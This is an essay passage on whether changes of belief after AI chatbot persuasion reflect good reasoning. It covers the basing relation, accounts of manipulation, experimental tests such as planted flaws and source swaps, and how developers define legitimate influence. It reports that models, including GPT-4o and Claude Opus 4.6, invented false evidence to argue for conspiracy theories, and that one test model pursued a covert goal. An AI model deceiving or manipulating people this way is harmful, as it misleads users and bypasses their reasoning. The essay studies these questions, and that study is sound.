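Philosophers call this kind of problem *underdetermination*: the data fit several explanations and do not settle which is right.

### How well the steps hold up

Experiments support step 1. When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. One reply is that good and bad arguments may still differ in how often they produce very large shifts. In that experiment, shifts of 40 points or more were over twice as common after the case against a theory as after the case for it. If equal numbers of people heard each side, about 70 per cent of those who moved that far had heard the case against. But the size of a shift helps to identify good arguments only where decisive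 evidence exists.

Step 2 is too strong. A fever is evidence of flu even though colds also cause fevers, provided that flu causes them more often. Similarly, a belief shift is evidence of a good argument to the extent that good arguments produce such shifts more often than bad arguments and cues do. The word "unlikely" also needs care. If nearly all the arguments in a collection are sound, any one of them is probably sound whether or not it persuades people.

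The best reply concerns step 3. If researchers know that their readers are careful and able to check an argument, bad arguments will seldom move those readers, so a shift raises the probability that the argument was good. Two earlier experiments give an idea of how much. Trouche and colleagues gave the same argument to people answering a puzzle it solved and to people answering one it didn't. Jones and colleagues had advisers argue for true and false quiz answers, which can stand in roughly for good and bad arguments. The last column assumes that the argument was as likely to be good as bad before anyone read it:

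| Readers | Moved by a good argument | Moved by a bad one | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an argument that moved them was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People solving a logic puzzle | 42% | 4% | 11 | 92% |
| Quiz-takers who were 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Quiz-takers who were 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 50% |

The first ratio is rough because the 4 per cent is one person out of 26. Still, a change of mind is good evidence about the argument when someone is working through a short proof, but almost no evidence when an unsure person is taking a quiz.

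Researchers could calculate these ratios only because they already knew which arguments or answers were right, so belief shifts are most informative where researchers least need them. But once researchers have established that a group of readers judges one kind of argument well, they can use those readers to assess similar arguments that nobody has checked. Step 4 still holds because it is about what a belief shift alone can show, and here the evidence also includes what researchers know about the readers.

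### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Someone may read and understand a good argument but believe its conclusion for a different reason. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the *basing relation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, so having a good reason isn't enough.

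The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of a reading of fortune-telling cards. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of it, and he recognises that the reasoning is correct. But the case is so grisly that he badly wants the murderer to have been found, and without the cards the reasoning could not have overcome this desire. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the belief comes solely from the cards. Either way, someone surveying the lawyer would find that he has a true belief and a sound argument for it, and could easily conclude that the argument persuaded him.

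The simplest account of basing is that a belief rests on a reason if the reason caused it. Alvin Plantinga's counterexample is a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Philosophers call such a sequence a *deviant causal chain*.

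Suppose a chatbot in a persuasion experiment gives a resident twenty true facts about speed limits, and he agrees with its conclusion because he is too tired to go on. The facts caused his new belief, and he might have kept his old one if the chatbot had left them out. But he doesn't believe the conclusion because of their content. An experiment that removes the facts can therefore show that they caused the shift without showing that people believed the conclusion for those reasons.

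Philosophers have tried to repair the causal account. Kevin McCain requires the reason to cause the belief directly, with no intermediate steps like the spilled tea. Ru Ye requires the reason to have its effect because the person believes it supports the conclusion, which the tired resident never considered. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two alternatives that are easier to turn into experiments. On one, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On the other, whether it rests on a reason depends on what the person would say in defence of the belief.

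### Bad arguments and manipulation

Giving a bad argument is not necessarily manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, which gives people reasons. They disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some think it bypasses or undermines reasoning, some think it tricks people into faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons, and some think it can consist of pressure such as nagging.

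Nobody bypassed Owen's reasoning, so his case fits the trickery account better. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The writer who invented the 71 per cent did this. A writer who had copied the figure in good faith from an unreliable website would not have manipulated Owen, but the argument would have been just as bad and would have changed his belief just as much.

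Whether an argument was manipulative can depend on what the persuader knew or cared about, which researchers can't find out by measuring the audience. Michael Klenk's account also covers persuaders who don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the audience. A developer comes close to this when they pick the reply that a program predicts will change beliefs the most, even if every statement in the reply is true. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and peer pressure need not involve trickery, so no single account clearly covers every case.

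### Trusting facts that nobody can check in time

A chatbot tells a resident that injuries fell on Elm Road after the speed limit changed. She can't check this before she replies, but she becomes more confident that the new limit works. She may have reasonably trusted the chatbot, or she may have failed to scrutinise the claim.

The case for trust is that people depend on others for most of what they know, and could learn little from doctors or historians if they had to verify everything themselves. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it, while David Hume thought such trust must rest on experience of how reliable people are. The resident's trust can meet either standard fairly well. In the large British study of political conversations, most of the models' claims were accurate, and the testimony calculation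 shows that even a modestly reliable source can justify a 12-point shift.

On the other hand, a chatbot told to persuade would have found something favourable to report whether or not the limit works. In the British study, the most persuasive models were also less accurate when told to use facts. A careful listener would allow for a speaker's motives, but people may not. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly reduce the effect. We would expect this whether people were judging the arguments for themselves or giving little thought to why the AI was making them.

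Both answers are partly right, because the resident may be accepting two things. One is that injuries fell on Elm Road, which it is often reasonable to take on trust. The other is that Elm Road is typical of the roads where the limit changed, which she has little reason to assume when the speaker is trying to persuade her. She can't look up the figure during the conversation, but she can ask what happened on the other roads. If she doesn't think to ask, she has failed to scrutinise the argument, even if she was right to believe every sentence in it.

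### Three ways to move 12 points

Suppose 100 residents start at 50 per cent confidence that the limit reduces injuries and read a leaflet that carries a professor's name. The evidence in it is sound and has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so by Bayes' rule they should end at about 62. The average shift is 12 points in each of these cases:

| | Individual shifts | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
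| Everyone weighs the evidence | 12 up | 62 |
| Everyone defers to the professor | 12 up | 62 |
| The residents split in half | 30 up or 6 down | 80 or 44 |

In the third case, the average shift is (30 − 6)/2 = 12 points, which equals the warranted shift, but every resident ends up 18 points away from the belief the evidence warrants. Half responded as if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, while the other half treated it as evidence against the limit, perhaps because the leaflet annoyed them.

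Researchers can identify the third case by looking at individual ratings, although random drift will blur the two clusters, and a control group is needed to show how much people's answers vary anyway. The first two cases produce identical ratings. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the leaflet or find out more about the residents:

| Test | If residents weigh the evidence | If residents defer to the professor |
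|---|---|---|
| Plant a visible flaw | Smaller shift | Still 12 points |
| Swap the professor for an unknown author | About 12 points | Smaller shift |
| Remove the evidence but keep the name and conclusion | Little or no shift | Still 12 points |
| Argue the opposite side with weaker evidence | Less than 12 points the other way | 12 points the other way |
| Correct a false claim that the argument needs | Belief falls back | Belief stays, unless they trust the corrector more |
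| Ask for the reason | They explain the evidence | They mention the professor |
| Compare with the Bayesian benchmark | A match | A match only by luck |

The evidence in this leaflet is sound, so the correction test needs a version that contains a false claim. Real readers will fall somewhere between the two columns.

### What the tests can and cannot show

Planting a flaw comes closest to testing whether people respond to the quality of an argument, because everything else in the leaflet can stay the same. But careful readers must be able to find the flaw. If they miss an invented statistic, that shows only that they had no way to check it.

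The test also needs many readers. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 26 points, as in one study of chatbots, researchers need about 300 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference, or somewhat fewer if they adjust for people's starting beliefs. The Nijmegen experiment had 30. Even a clear result applies only to the kind of flaw the researchers planted.

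Swapping the source of an argument can show whether people care who is speaking, but not whether they are wrong to care, since the source may be evidence about figures they can't check. Researchers could address this by swapping the source of two arguments, one that readers can check in full and one that depends on an outside statistic. Reasonable readers should respond to the source mainly in the second case. If a professor's name adds just as much to the argument they can check, they are probably deferring when they don't need to.

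Removing the evidence shows how much of the shift depends on it, but not whether people weighed it. This test can also miss a reason that mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief that rests on two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. The table stays up without the fifth leg. Similarly, a resident who finds both the evidence and the professor sufficient will still be persuaded when either is missing.

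Evidence and authority are also hard to separate in practice. In an analysis of what GPT-4 wrote in *Just the Facts*, belief fell a further 4.9 points when factual and reasoned rebuttal increased by one standard deviation, and a further 3.2 points when citing sources and experts increased by the same amount. The difference between the two could be chance. Rapport made almost no difference. This is good evidence that friendliness doesn't explain the fall in belief, but weaker evidence about whether people were assessing the facts or trusting the institutions behind them.

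Arguing the opposite side as well shows whether an audience will accept whichever side a persuader takes. If people move equally far in both directions, they are not distinguishing between the two cases as presented. But the test shows little about any single argument, because the side with better evidence may argue badly, and the side with worse evidence may hide the difference by inventing or omitting facts.

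Correcting a false claim tests whether people give up a belief when they lose the reason for it. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell below its starting point after a second model rebutted the first one's falsehoods. But people may have deferred to the second model or felt embarrassed at being fooled. Researchers could check for this by correcting an equally prominent claim that the argument doesn't need. If belief falls just as far, losing the reason didn't cause the drop.

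A belief that survives a correction may still have once depended on the corrected claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who infers that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from her beliefs that he was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries. She later realises that this inference is invalid, but by then she also believes that he won the Nobel Prize and that all the literature laureates are great poets, so she keeps her original belief for a different reason.

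It is easy to ask people for their reasons, and their answers give some information. In *Just the Facts*, 22 per cent of participants whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less included a criticism when they explained what had persuaded them, compared with 6 per cent of those whose belief had fallen further. But people can easily write "it gave good facts" without remembering any of the facts. Questions about the content would be more demanding. For example, the model's messages included the fact that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Researchers could ask why the flag stood out from its pole on the moon, where there is no wind, and then ask about a photograph that wasn't in those messages.

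A good answer would show that someone has the reason, but the superstitious lawyer could also give one. Some people who believe something for a reason can't state that reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, imagines a bar that plays subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. The customers come to believe this without being aware of the messages, and he thinks their belief could still be based on the messages.

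The Bayesian benchmark is better at ruling out good reasoning than at confirming it. People who move further than the evidence warrants must have responded to something else as well or given the evidence too much weight. A shift that matches the benchmark is weaker evidence of how people reasoned, since the residents who deferred to the professor also ended at 62. The benchmark also requires a factual claim and an agreed likelihood ratio, which many political questions lack.

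Researchers can learn more by repeating any of these tests a month later than by checking only whether the shift has lasted. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it, and a belief can also outlast a bad reason that its owner has forgotten. But if people still hold the new belief and can still explain the evidence for it, they are less likely to have been just polite or briefly impressed.

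Combining tests that fail in different ways helps most. For example, a leaflet could appear in four versions, with sound or flawed reasoning and with a professor's name or an unknown author's. Readers who weigh the reasoning should find the flawed versions less persuasive under either name, while those who only defer to the author should be persuaded more by the professor's versions, flawed or not. *Just the Facts* combined several tests, but the model always argued against the theory and the researchers planted no flaws in its arguments, so the study can't show whether people could tell good uses of facts from bad ones.

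### How AI developers define legitimate influence

Developers mostly define legitimate influence by the means a model uses rather than by how much people's beliefs change. Writing for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals, relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and lets people reflect before deciding. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

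They also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes *process harm*, because it fails to respect a person's ability to reason and decide. It causes *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. They measured process harm by counting manipulative devices in the model's messages, and used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. By their own definition, however, persuasion without these devices is not necessarily rational. Even the version of the model not instructed to manipulate pursued a covert goal.

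In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits to not allowing their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That commitment doesn't specify where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the document included clearer guidance on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for persuasion because a model can mislead a user just by going along with a mistake.

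The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should change people's beliefs and actions only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, providing demonstrations and giving well-reasoned arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant. By this standard, a chatbot could describe the suffering of victims' families to explain why spreading a false theory is cruel, but that would be a poor way to convince someone that the theory is false.

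The constitution also rules out paltering, since it forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may still write a one-sided essay when a user requests one, since both know it doesn't state Claude's own views.

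That exception doesn't cover people who don't know a chatbot has instructions to mislead them. The constitution says businesses using Claude cannot instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them. But when researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it nearly always complied, and many of its claims were false.
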